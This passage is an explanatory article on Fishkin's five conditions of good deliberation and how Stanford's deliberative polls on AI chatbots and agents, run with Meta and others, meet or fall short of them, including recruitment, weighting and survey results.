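# Fishkin's five conditions of good deliberation and their use in public forums on AI

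## The five conditions and the deliberative poll

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, studies how ordinary people reason together about public questions. He judges such deliberation by five conditions: information, substantive balance, diversity, conscientiousness and equal consideration. He also invented the deliberative poll, which surveys a representative sample before and after its members read balanced materials, talk in small groups and question experts. Governments, broadcasters and electric utilities have used the method since 1994. Since 2023 his Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has applied it to AI chatbots, AI agents (systems that carry out actions for a user, such as booking or buying) and AI law. It ran several of these polls with Meta, the owner of Facebook.

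### What ordinary polls record

The deliberative poll grew out of disappointment with ordinary polling. George Gallup, who developed the modern opinion poll in the 1930s, hoped it would bring the New England town meeting to a whole nation. Citizens would follow their leaders' arguments in newspapers and on the radio, and leaders would learn citizens' views from polls. Random sampling gave pollsters a fair cross-section of the public, but it gave the people sampled no reason to think about the questions.

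In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs explained why most citizens would not study policy closely. Working through a proposal takes hours, and one vote among millions has almost no chance of deciding the outcome, so even a citizen with a lot at stake gains next to nothing by studying. Downs called this rational ignorance. Survey data show signs of it. The political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same question two years apart, and found a pattern close to what one would see if a small share never changed their minds and a much larger share answered at random. He called the random answers "non-attitudes". Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell suspect in *Considered Opinions* that opinions based on a little thought are more common than answers based on none. Fishkin adds in *Nation in a Room* that people tend to cluster with others who think as they do, so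 the thinking they do is rarely challenged.

Some political scientists doubt that any of this matters. Perhaps people use shortcuts to arrive at roughly the preferences they would hold if they knew more, or perhaps individual mistakes cancel out in the total. On either view, informing a random sample should leave its overall opinion about the same. But Fishkin's *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical* reports that more than two-thirds of the opinion questions in deliberative polls showed a significant change. This is strong evidence against the claim that mistakes cancel out, at least on the subjects sponsors have chosen, but it is not evidence that the later opinions are better. Judging that requires an account of good deliberation, and Fishkin's account consists of five conditions.

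### From the 1988 proposal to the steps of a poll

Fishkin first proposed a deliberative poll in the *Atlantic Monthly* in August 1988 and expanded the idea into a book in 1991, according to *Deliberative Polling®* (2009), an entry in Participedia's online catalogue of participation methods. Time's *Public Opinion* described the early version as a plan to fly a random sample of the electorate to one place to meet the presidential candidates. Fishkin (2019) recounts an ancient precedent in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*. In fourth-century Athens, a decree of the Assembly could become law only if a panel of citizens chosen by lot approved it after spending a day hearing the arguments for and against.

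The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester, England, on 15 April 1994. Later polls have followed the same sequence, though many are now online.

A deliberative poll begins with a survey. In Britain, interviewers questioned 869 people drawn at random from the electoral register and invited them to the weekend only at the end of the interview. This order allows the organisers to compare those who came with those who stayed at home. The organisers offered expenses, £50 and the prospect of appearing on television, and 301 people came.

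Participants next receive briefing materials that set out the proposals with arguments for and against each. An advisory board of people with opposing stakes in the issue typically checks the materials for accuracy and balance. Participants also start to read and talk on their own in the weeks before the event, and this unsupervised preparation tends to be lopsided. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, cite a Danish poll held before the 2000 referendum on the euro, in which participants took an extra survey on arrival. Before the weekend, supporters of the euro had mostly learned facts that suited the "yes" side, and opponents facts that suited the "no" side. During the weekend, each camp learned more of the facts that suited the other side. Few findings bear as directly on the effect of balance, though this one comes from a single poll.

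The organisers then assign participants at random to small groups of ten to twenty. A trained moderator encourages quiet participants to speak, restrains talkative ones and makes sure the group discusses the main arguments in the briefing. Each group also drafts questions for the plenary sessions, where experts with differing views, and sometimes politicians, answer them. In Manchester, participants spent five and a half hours of the weekend in small groups and another five questioning experts and members of Parliament.

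Finally, the participants answer the original survey questions again, in confidence. Many polls add a control group that does not deliberate, in case a news event changed everyone's opinions. The control group answers both surveys, though in some early polls it answered only the second. In *New Kind of Poll Aims to Create an 'Authentic Public Voice'*, Fishkin told The Christian Science Monitor that participants in the Manchester poll remained tough on crime but saw more clearly how little prison could do about it, and wanted different treatment for first-time offenders.

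The lab's page *What is Deliberative Polling®?* says that the changes in opinion represent the conclusions the public would reach if people had the chance to become more informed and engaged. The public as a whole never does this, so the inference is hypothetical, which Fishkin acknowledges is both the merit of the method and its weak point. The inference assumes that the sample resembles the public and that it deliberated under good conditions. Random sampling supports the first assumption, and the five conditions spell out the second.

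### The five conditions

Fishkin defines them in his book *When the People Speak* (2009), each as an extent:

- *Information* is how far participants have access to reasonably accurate information which they themselves believe to be relevant.
- *Substantive balance* is how far arguments from one side or perspective meet with an answer from people who hold another.
- *Diversity* is how far the participants in a discussion represent the major positions found among the public.
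- *Conscientiousness* is how far participants sincerely weigh the merits of the arguments.
- *Equal consideration* is how far the group takes every argument on its merits, whichever participant offers it.

Participants decide what information is relevant, which is one reason for letting them put their own questions to experts. Balance requires the sides to answer each other's arguments, so equal speaking time is not enough if they ignore each other. Diversity here means diversity of positions, which a group with the right mix of ages, sexes and incomes could still lack.

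In an earlier version of the list, from 2005, Fishkin and Luskin said discussion should be informed, balanced, conscientious, substantive and comprehensive. "Balanced" had changed little by 2009. "Informed" meant that arguments had to rest on reasonably accurate facts, whereas the 2009 condition concerns what participants are able to find out. "Conscientious" meant being willing to talk and listen with civility and respect. By 2009 it meant weighing arguments sincerely, which had been part of "substantive" in 2005. The other part of "substantive", that it should not matter who makes an argument, had become equal consideration.

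The change from "comprehensive" to "diversity" matters most in practice. Under the 2005 definition, every view held by a significant portion of the population had to receive attention, which a good briefing paper or an alert moderator could ensure. The 2009 definition calls for participants who represent those views.

The phrase "equal consideration" can also mislead, because its meaning changed. In 2005 Fishkin and Luskin used it to define political equality, meaning that everyone's preferences are counted equally, but in the 2009 list it applies to arguments. The difference matters because a meeting can count every vote equally and still ignore much of what its members said.

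Each condition is defined as an extent, so a discussion satisfies it more or less, and the definitions set no pass mark. Paraphrases tend to lose this. *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, a study that borrows the five conditions, describes the first as accurate and relevant data being available to all participants, which sounds like a requirement that is either met or not. Fishkin and Luskin treat deliberation as a continuum, with a little in everyday conversation and a good deal more in a well-run weekend of discussion. They also say that it is an open question how much each condition contributes to the changes they observe. A deliberative poll delivers everything as a single treatment, so researchers cannot tell from a large shift of opinion whether the briefing, the moderators or the mix of people produced it.

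The conditions are also procedural. Other theorists of deliberative democracy, including Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, expect people to offer reasons that everyone could accept. Fishkin lets participants tell personal stories or argue from self-interest. A group could therefore do well on all five conditions and still reach a conclusion that is mistaken or cruel to a minority. Fishkin lists avoiding majority tyranny as a separate principle, which deliberative democracy itself neither requires nor rules out.

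The conditions do not require agreement either. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) still describes a method in which organisers poll participants before and after deliberation without asking them for a shared conclusion. The main reason is a worry about juries. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a group that starts on one side of an issue tends to move further toward that side, partly because members adjust to one another and partly because most of the arguments they hear favour it. A confidential questionnaire reduces the pressure to adjust to others, and balanced materials make the arguments less one-sided. Fishkin and Luskin report that about half of their small groups moved further toward the side they started on, so there was no general drift to the extremes. In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin adds that juries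 settle questions of fact. Policy questions are about what should be done, and in his view a dozen or even 25 people are too few for anyone to check whether they represent the public that has to live with the answer.

### Deliberation, political equality and mass participation

All five conditions concern the quality of a discussion, not who had a chance to join it, how many did, or whether anybody in power listened. Fishkin's 2025 book on whether deliberation can cure democracy's ills sets wider requirements. Salon (2025) lists the book's four criteria for a government that reflects the will of the people: inclusion on an equal basis, meaningful choice, consequential deliberation and impact on policy. The five conditions help with consequential deliberation.

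Fishkin defines political equality as a decision process weighing each person's views equally, so that everyone has the same theoretical chance of casting the deciding vote. A lottery preserves it because everyone is equally likely to be drawn. He defines participation as what ordinary citizens do to influence politics, policy or the debate about them, and mass participation as most citizens doing so. He argues that familiar institutions can deliver any two of deliberation, political equality and mass participation, but only at the expense of the third. He calls this the trilemma of democratic reform.

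A referendum combines equality with mass participation, but it leaves each voter in the position Downs described, with one vote in millions and little reason to study the issue. Open public meetings combine participation with deliberation, but they attract people with time, strong feelings or an organisation behind them. Open online consultations have the same problem of self-selection. Fishkin's example is the Citizen's Briefing Book, which Barack Obama's transition team opened to anyone during two wars and an economic crisis, and in which legalising marijuana and online gambling came out as the highest priorities. A random sample that deliberates combines equality with deliberation, but it leaves out almost the entire population. Each member has one vote in a few hundred and is one of about fifteen voices in discussion, which makes learning about the issue worth the effort.

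The trilemma is a regularity rather than a logical impossibility, because the argument for it rests on incentives, which can change. Fishkin thinks one way out is Deliberation Day, a national holiday he proposed with the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, on which the state would pay every voter to take part in local meetings modelled on the deliberative poll. No country has tried it. Until one does, the deliberative poll remains a kind of mini-public, a small group of ordinary people, chosen to mirror a population, that deliberates on a public question. It is therefore subject to the dispute over what authority such groups can have over everyone else.

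### An invented example

Consider a made-up case in which ten people in a deliberative poll discuss whether a chatbot may remember past conversations without telling the user. Some members say it may, because a chatbot that remembers a peanut allergy is more useful and notices are a nuisance. Others would allow memory only if the user knows about it. A third camp, large among the public, wants no memory at all. Any one of the five conditions can fail in this discussion while the other four hold.

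The information condition fails if the briefing falsely states that users can delete whatever the chatbot has stored. Even if all three camps are present, answer one another and weigh what they hear with care, they are judging the chatbot by a false description.

In another version of the example, the briefing is corrected and those in favour argue that people click notices away unread. The others say they still want notices and explain why privacy matters to them, but nobody responds to the point about clicking. The group has accurate facts and a full range of opinion, but it lacks substantive balance on this point because one side's argument has gone unanswered.

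Diversity fails if the random draw selects nobody from the third camp, which opposes any memory. The other two camps may debate notices very well, and the moderator may read out the briefing's case for the missing position, which might have satisfied the 2005 list. But nobody present holds that position and could say what the briefing left out.

Equal consideration can fail when a group's attention to an argument depends on who makes it. For example, a retired cleaner points out that families share phones, so the chatbot might reveal one person's conversations to another, and the group moves on. Twenty minutes later, a software engineer says the same thing and the group discusses it at length. The participants answered the argument and weighed it sincerely, but only after the engineer made it.

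Conscientiousness is the hardest condition to isolate. Suppose all ten participants made up their minds before they arrived. They reply to every point politely and accurately, and treat the cleaner exactly as they treat the engineer, but none of them considers whether an argument is any good. The session would look successful in a transcript. On a strict reading, equal consideration has failed too, since nobody judged any argument on its merits. Conscientiousness fails alone only if equal consideration means that no speaker gets a worse hearing than another.

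## How the Stanford lab builds and measures each condition

The lab held its Meta-sponsored deliberative poll on chatbots online on 28 and 29 October 2023, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Each country's participants deliberated separately and in their own language, so *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) treats the event as four independent polls. It reports the recruitment figures, the knowledge scores and the control group's answers, so outsiders can check much of what the lab did to meet Fishkin's conditions.

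### Information

The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural research to policy, wrote the educational materials. Democracy Technologies, an online magazine that sent an observer, describes a 50-page pack explaining how chatbots work and what the groups would discuss. The organisers also showed video versions during the event.

The groups also put questions to experts. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* explains how groups on the lab's platform usually choose these questions. In the last 15 minutes, every member can submit a question, and the group ranks and edits the submissions, then votes on which two to send to the plenary session.

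The lab tells human moderators not to correct false statements in the small groups, and its platform does no fact-checking, though it keeps vetted arguments on the screen. Meta gives the expert panels the job of correcting misinformation that comes up in discussion. But a panel receives only two questions from each group, so it can correct only the errors those questions reveal.

The lab measured learning with five questions, which participants answered before and after the forum. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

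| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way of using chatbots | 39.8 → 45.2 | 40.2 → 45.1 | 59.8 → 63.0 | 69.1 → 76.0 |
| Challenges of using them | 23.1 → 26.3 | 30.8 → 43.4 | 33.4 → 46.6 | 51.2 → 63.4 |
| How they work | 38.2 → 36.5 | 43.9 → 49.4 | 40.5 → 46.8 | 29.5 → 37.3 |
| What "hallucinations" are | 25.3 → 32.7 | 39.5 → 60.0 | 29.1 → 45.5 | 34.0 → 49.6 |
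| What data language models train on | 22.9 → 27.3 | 27.7 → 41.3 | 12.9 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 |

The biggest gains came on "hallucinations", false statements that a chatbot presents as facts. The share of correct answers rose by 7.4 percentage points in Brazil and 20.5 in Germany. Most of the learning seems to have filled gaps in knowledge, since "don't know" responses fell as correct answers rose on questions with a single right answer.

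The questions test whether participants absorbed the briefing, which contained every answer, so a briefing with a serious omission could have produced the same scores. Chang and colleagues report scores for participants only, and some of the learning may have come from elsewhere, since the share who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 points between the two surveys. A majority answered correctly afterwards in only four of the table's twenty cases, and two-thirds of the Brazilians still could not say what a hallucination was. Fishkin's condition requires access to information, so low scores do not prove that it failed, but they do count against calling the results the views of a well-informed public.

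There is better evidence that the forum helped people form opinions. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) found that "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and hardly changed in the control group.

### Substantive balance

The agenda consisted of 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts for the plenary sessions, where a panel of six answered questions. Fishkin calls these "panels of competing experts" in *Navigating the Future of AI*, an announcement from Stanford CDDRL, the university centre that houses the lab. But the overlap between committee and panel is a weakness, because if the committee missed an argument when it checked the briefing, its experts may well have missed it again on stage.

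The November 2025 forum on AI agents, which involved six companies including Meta and Microsoft, had a similar overlap, with some of those who vetted its briefing also serving as panelists. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* lists among the vetters two non-profits (the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology) and academics from two Indian institutions. The Collective Intelligence Project also advised the forum, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. None of the listed organisations is a technology company, which offers some protection against a briefing that flatters the sponsors. Balance also requires vetters who disagree with one another about agents, and their affiliations don't show whether they did.

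The wording of a proposal can bias a discussion before anyone reads the arguments. One October 2023 proposal was that chatbots should draw on a person's earlier chats, with or without telling them, "to offer the best user experience". This wording includes the benefit but leaves the privacy risk to the list of objections. Participants turned against the proposal despite its wording.

Democracy Technologies watched one group discuss a proposal that informed users may use chatbots "in any way they like, including romantic relationships". The first speaker saw no problem and mentioned the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. Another found the idea creepy, then added that it might do less harm than prostitution. This is roughly what Fishkin means by balance, since the second speaker answered the first and then offered a point for the other side. Chang and colleagues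 do not count how many arguments drew a reply, and they leave participants' reasoning to later publications.

### Diversity

The polling company YouGov recruited participants from its opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys. This is a weaker starting point than the 1994 random draw from the electoral register. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in the four countries and asked whether they would like to join online discussions, and about a third (5,476) said they were interested. YouGov invited 3,974 of them to deliberate and put the other 1,502 in the control group. The final 1,545 participants were 39% of those invited and 9.5% of everyone interviewed.

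YouGov then weighted the answers so that each country's sample matched its adult population on age, sex and education, and in the United States also on race. This method, called raking, gives more weight to people from groups underrepresented in the sample. Correcting the mix of ages can distort the mix of education levels, so the calculation adjusts for each characteristic in turn and repeats until they all match.

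Some of these corrections were large. Only 26 of the 336 Brazilian participants, or 7.7%, had no more than primary schooling. In a later comparison by Chang and colleagues, their share is 21.7%, apparently because of the weights, so each of the 26 counted as almost three people. Weighting works if these participants think like people with the same schooling who did not come. But it doesn't change who took part in the discussion, which is what Fishkin's condition is about. In Spain, only four of the 414 participants had just primary schooling, so most discussion groups there must have had no such member. Chang and colleagues still report gaps of 30 to 40 points between Spaniards with this level of education and the rest, apparently based on those four people.

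Even if the national sample were perfect, some small groups would lack views found in it. If one person in ten holds a position, about 35% of random groups of ten will include nobody who holds it.

Chang and colleagues also checked whether participants and the control group held similar opinions before the forum. The two groups differed significantly on one of the 36 proposals in the United States, two in Spain and three in Brazil, which is about what chance would produce. In Germany they differed on 13. The widest gap was on romantic relationships with chatbots, which the control group rated 4.83 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the participants 3.77.

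Chang and colleagues call the gaps between the two German groups small and note that both groups were always on the same side of the scale. But the effects of deliberation were small too, and only two in the whole forum exceeded one point. Goyal and colleagues describe the assignment to the groups as random, in which case the two German groups should have started out alike. The gaps probably arose because 81% of the control group completed its only remaining task, a second questionnaire, while 40% of those invited to deliberate spent a weekend doing so. The lab handles such gaps with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change among participants. This removes the difference in starting points, but it assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the forum, which is less plausible when they started out different.

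The evidence does not support Chang and colleagues' claim that the results are "generalizable" to each country's population. They base the claim on the participants being highly representative and on the weights. Everyone in the control group had also expressed interest, so a comparison with it cannot show how participants differed from the 10,868 people who had not. The Manchester organisers could compare participants with those who stayed at home. Around 60% of participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot beforehand, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and weighting by age, sex and education does not correct for an interest in the technology. This may not matter for most proposals, because users and non-users largely agreed on them. In the United States, though, they differed by 20 to 30 points on whether people should be free to use chatbots in any way they like. It is safest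 to read the results as describing adults who were willing to spend a weekend on AI, with extra caution about Germany.

### Equal consideration and conscientiousness

The October 2023 groups had no human moderator. They met on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, video software the lab developed with Stanford's Crowdsourced Democracy Team. Anyone who wants to speak clicks a button and joins a queue the whole group can see. A turn lasts up to 45 seconds, and others can interrupt for 15 seconds, usually to report a technical problem. After 20 seconds of silence, the platform prompts everyone to speak. It also prompts individuals privately, typically when they have said nothing for three minutes, and some of these prompts contain the briefing argument the group has discussed least.

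To detect incivility, the platform transcribes the conversation and scores it for toxic language. When a remark scores too high or triggers a word filter, the platform polls the other members about it and passes the result to a human supervisor, who can temporarily silence the speaker or remove them. A group can also vote to move on to the next proposal early.

All of this gives people an equal chance to speak, but it does not ensure that their views get equal consideration. The designers also had aims besides equal speaking, and early trials showed a preference for the simple queue over a weighted one that was slightly more equitable but harder to follow. The observer from Democracy Technologies saw that many participants did not realise they could end a turn early, so the group sat in silence until the clock ran out. The observer also saw some people keep their cameras off and say nothing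 despite repeated prompts.

On average, though, the prompts work. The platform skips some of them at random, and *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) uses this to compare what people did with and without one. A private prompt made a silent participant 65% more likely to ask for a turn within 30 seconds. The language model GPT-4 rated the statements that followed about as good as the others, on criteria such as whether they gave examples or built on what came before. In a test against eight human annotators, the model did better than individual annotators, but the average of three annotators beat it on every criterion.

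None of this shows whether participants listened to each other. Participants in every country rated the small groups above 8 out of 10, but people can enjoy a discussion even when an engineer gets credit for a cleaner's argument. The Behavioural Insights Team read a sample of the discussions and called them nuanced and reasoned, though it had helped design and run the forum.

Goyal and colleagues studied transcripts from a 2021 event at 38 American colleges and universities. They used language models to code 6,232 statements from 116 group discussions for which side each took and how well the speaker justified it. When one group's statements about a proposal were one point more favourable than another's on a three-point scale (oppose, neutral, support), its average opinion of the proposal rose by 1.6 points more on a scale from 0 to 10. Members who said nothing about a proposal, 28% of the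 group on average, moved in the same direction but somewhat less. The link was stronger where the statements were better justified, but the novelty of the arguments made no detectable difference.

This suggests that people responded to reasons, but some participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly. "Justification" is also too strong a name for the measure, because the model scored whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", and a vivid story can persuade people whether or not it is a good argument.

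For the October 2023 forum, the researchers could not match transcripts to survey questions, so they ranked participants by how much they favoured each proposal and measured how far the order changed between the first survey and the second. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. If everybody moves up two points, the order doesn't change and tau is 1. The median was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, so about 34% of pairs swapped places among those who deliberated and 31% among those who did not. Goyal and colleagues take the extra swapping as a sign of genuine reconsideration. The difference appeared on 41 of 44 questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and participants who came away confused would change order too.

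### Whose arguments get heard

The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that some people's arguments count for less, however good they are. She drew on studies of American juries, in which men and people of higher status talked more and had more influence. Deliberation also favours a calm, general style of argument that educated people learn to use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, similarly complains that, in practice, an emphasis on rational and empirical argument often lets professionals and graduates dominate.

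Defenders of the deliberative poll can reply that Fishkin welcomes personal stories, that the queue ignores status, and that nobody can speak for more than 45 seconds while others are waiting. The 2021 transcripts offer slight support for this reply, since examples and anecdotes were associated with larger changes of opinion. But Goyal and colleagues deliberately left out who was speaking, which is the subject of Sanders's objection. Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, divides the worry into a difficulty in speaking logically and a tendency to defer to more advantaged people. Kim matched speeches on the platform to the speakers' survey answers. Nobody can say that the October 2023 forum met the condition of equal consideration until someone analyzes it in the same way.

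*Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* extends the objection to the concepts that people bring to a debate. Even under the fairest rules, these may mostly reflect the outlook of advantaged groups, which leaves others without the words for their own experience. The platform could make this worse, because its prompts remind a group only of neglected arguments that are already in the briefing. If the experts missed a point, the group relies on a participant to raise it.

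### Group polarization

Sunstein worried that a group leaning one way will talk itself further in that direction. The October 2023 results are some evidence against this. Goyal and colleagues found that participants' answers moved closer together on 40 of the 44 questions and further apart on four. But answers in the control group also converged on nearly every question, so part of the convergence comes from taking the same survey twice. At Meta's 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality, disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions among participants and on two in the control group.

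A narrower spread of answers across a country also does not refute Sunstein's objection. *Deliberative Distortions?* separates polarization, in which a group becomes more extreme on the side where it started, from homogenization, in which its members converge on the same view, and a group can do both at once. It is better to track each small group's average, as Fishkin and Luskin did when they found that only about half of the groups moved further toward their initial side.

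The 2021 transcripts are mixed evidence on whether deliberation polarizes groups. Groups shifted toward whichever side spoke up more, and Sunstein thinks one-sided talk is how polarization happens. But groups that began more favourable to a proposal than the rest tended to lose support for it, which is the opposite of a drift to the extremes. Chance variation in survey answers would produce some of that pattern. Sunstein's mechanism may well be at work in these groups without being strong enough to decide where they end up.

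### Facilitation by algorithm

In *Emancipation cannot be programmed*, Alnemr objects to using software as the moderator. Experts design these forums, and citizens can neither influence nor scrutinise the algorithms that run them. The process could therefore be undemocratic even if the discussion is excellent.

The platform's designers have a partial answer. The software does not give opinions or sum up the discussion, the group decides when to move on, and human supervisors handle complaints. The designers also cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. This is good evidence that automation does not distort the results, but Alnemr's complaint is about who controls the design, and participants can vote only within rules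 that somebody else wrote.

From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault in the platform kept the prompts to speak from appearing on participants' screens, although the system logged them as shown. This period includes the November 2025 forum on AI agents. Quiet participants got no automatic encouragement, and because they had never seen the prompts, they could hardly have known that any were missing. The designers have since disclosed the fault in the platform's published change log, so outside researchers can take it into account, but participants had no way to object at the time.

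## What participants concluded about chatbots and agents

Three of the lab's deliberative polls asked how AI systems should treat the people who use them.

| Forum | Countries | Participants | Scheduled small-group time | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | 3.8 hours | What principles should guide how generative AI engages with users? |
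| October 2024, agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | 3 hours | How proactive and personal should agents be, and how should they interact with users? |
| November 2025, agents | India, United States | 503 | 2.5 hours | How should people use agents, and where do they see the most value in them? |

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* gives the times and also reports how long people stayed. In October 2023, participants spent an average of about two hours in the small groups, little more than half the scheduled time. Participants in the 1994 Manchester poll had five and a half hours.

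### Chatbots in October 2023

Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table gives the percentage in favour before and after the forum, as Chang and colleagues report it.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past chats even if the user doesn't know | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
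| Use past chats if the user knows | 78.0 → 77.6 | 77.0 → 74.4 | 73.1 → 84.4 | 67.2 → 74.5 |
| Use past chats if the user knows and can delete them | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |
| Be as human-like as possible even if the user doesn't know | 27.2 → 23.6 | 17.1 → 14.8 | 18.0 → 18.8 | 23.4 → 18.7 |
| Be as human-like as possible if the user knows | 52.7 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 57.9 | 45.9 → 61.5 | 47.1 → 51.7 |
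| Limit conversations to friendly companionship | 72.5 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 76.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |
| Allow any use, including romance, if the user knows | 37.6 → 37.7 | 25.7 → 37.2 | 30.1 → 37.2 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| Allow any legal use, whether or not the user knows | 65.3 → 63.7 | 50.1 → 47.3 | 50.2 → 47.5 | 46.3 → 41.8 |

Participants objected to chatbots using past chats in secret. Before the forum, more Americans favoured this than opposed it, and afterwards 51.8% were opposed. But about three-quarters or more in every country accepted a chatbot remembering past chats if the user knew about it, and support was higher still if the user could delete the history.

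Opinions on human-like chatbots followed the same pattern, with more disagreement. When the survey asked simply whether chatbots should be human-like, 53.7% of Spaniards said yes after the forum, compared with 48.2% of Brazilians, 43.4% of Americans and 39.6% of Germans. The Spanish figure had risen by 16 points. Chang and colleagues interpret this as 16% of Spanish participants changing their minds, but the 16 points are a net change. Some of the rise probably came from people who had no opinion beforehand, since "don't know" answers fell by almost six points.

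The answers on romance are harder to reconcile. Only about 37% in each country would let informed users use a chatbot however they like, including for romance. A larger share in every country would allow any legal use, whether or not the user knows the facts. Romance with a chatbot is legal, so anyone who accepts the broader permission should accept the narrower one. In Brazil, at least 26% of participants supported only the broader one, even after a weekend of discussion. The gap shrank by around half in the other three countries, but the control groups' answers to the two proposals also moved closer together. Support also varied by age. Before the forum, Americans aged 44 and under were 20 to 40 points more favourable than older Americans to romantic and unrestricted use.

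Participants chose among four options for how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. A single notice at sign-up was the most popular option, with 39% in the United States and up to 49% in Germany, and Chang and colleagues name it as the favourite. However, two of the other options involved repeated reminders, so people who wanted more than one notice split their vote. Together, those two options had the support of 56% of participants in the United States and 49% in both Brazil and Spain, more than the sign-up notice had in any of those countries. The sign-up notice stayed ahead only in Germany, by 49% to 47%.

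Participants' support for a notice with every reply fell from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain, while support for periodic notices rose. At most 5% of participants in any country thought notices were unnecessary.

### How much of the change came from the forum

The lab uses difference-in-differences to estimate how much of a change the forum caused. The American answers on secret use of past chats are one example.

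| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.96 |
| Control group | 5.14 | 4.77 | −0.37 |

Support fell by 0.96 points among participants and by 0.37 points in the control group, whose members had not deliberated. The difference, a drop of about 0.6 points, is credited to the forum. If the control group is a fair guide, more than a third of the drop among participants would have happened without the forum.

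Chang and colleagues repeat this calculation for 36 proposals in four countries, which makes 144 comparisons. Thirty were statistically significant: seven in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. A result counts as significant here if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, so about seven of the 144 would pass even if the forum had no effect. The same people answered every question, so false positives can come in clusters, but 30 is still far too many to attribute to chance. Ten of the 30 also pass a stricter 1% test, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

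So the participants' opinions did change differently from the control group's. But the count does not show which of the 30 results are flukes, and some look doubtful on inspection.

In the United States, participants changed significantly on 16 of the 36 proposals between the two surveys. Only four results remained significant once the control group's changes were subtracted, partly because the subtraction adds the control group's sampling error to the participants' own. In three of those four, the two groups started apart and then converged. For example, participants' support for using past chats if the user knows and can delete them rose from 6.98 to 7.50, while the control group went from 7.49 to 7.50. If the initial gap was real, deliberation raised support by half a point. If the gap arose by chance in the first survey, participants ended up where they would have been without the forum.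 Support for citing only peer-reviewed science or major press outlets is open to the same two readings, since both groups finished at 6.76. Secret use of past chats is the only one of the four results in which the groups started level and finished apart.

The German results are weaker still. Five of the eight concern proposals on which participants and the control group already differed significantly before the forum, and in all five the gap narrowed. One of these, on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country, had the largest German effect, a full point. Participants' ratings started lower and rose by about half a point, while the control group's fell by about as much.

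Spain and Brazil provide better evidence. In Spain, participants and controls gave almost identical ratings beforehand (7.32 and 7.33) to using past chats if the user knows and can delete them. Afterwards, the participants' rating was 8.15 and the controls' was 7.17. In Brazil, participants' support for secret use of past chats fell by more than a point, while the control group's barely changed. The two Brazilian groups already differed in the first survey, but the gap grew, which would be unexpected if the initial difference had been an accident of that survey.

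### Unequal completion

Even the cleanest of these results depends on who completed the study. Of the people invited to deliberate, 39% did so, compared with 74% of the control group. Nearly all the attrition came before the discussions began, since the platform assigned 1,602 people to a room and 1,545 of them appear in the results.

Random assignment makes two groups alike only at the moment of assignment. The people who chose to attend the weekend event may have been those whose interest in AI was already growing that month, so their opinions might have shifted more than the control group's even without the event. Difference-in-differences cannot correct for this.

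Medical researchers deal with this problem by comparing everyone they offered a treatment with everyone they did not, whether or not the patients took it. That comparison isn't possible here because the lab sent the second survey only to invitees who attended. The safest reading is that the 30 results show how people who came to the forum changed relative to people who answered two questionnaires. Deliberation is the most likely reason for the larger differences, because it is hard to see why growing interest in AI alone would turn Brazilians against secret memory in particular.

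A separate experiment gives this reading some support. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, asked 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six language models, for about ten minutes on average. Most discussed policy proposals, 34 of which came from the October 2023 forum, while a randomly chosen quarter talked about travel. The policy chats tended to move average opinion on the forum's proposals in the same direction as the forum had, and the travel chats did not. The forum's shifts are therefore unlikely to be just noise or peculiar to the people who attended. The experiment doesn't show that the shifts were improvements, since the models may have repeated much the same arguments as the briefing. Hewitt and colleagues propose deliberative polls as a standard for judging whether a chatbot's influence is healthy, so they largely assume that the deliberation is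 good.

### Did the forum make people more positive about AI?

Chang and colleagues list a rise in positive views of AI among their main findings. The share of participants who thought AI has a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, from 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany, from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain.

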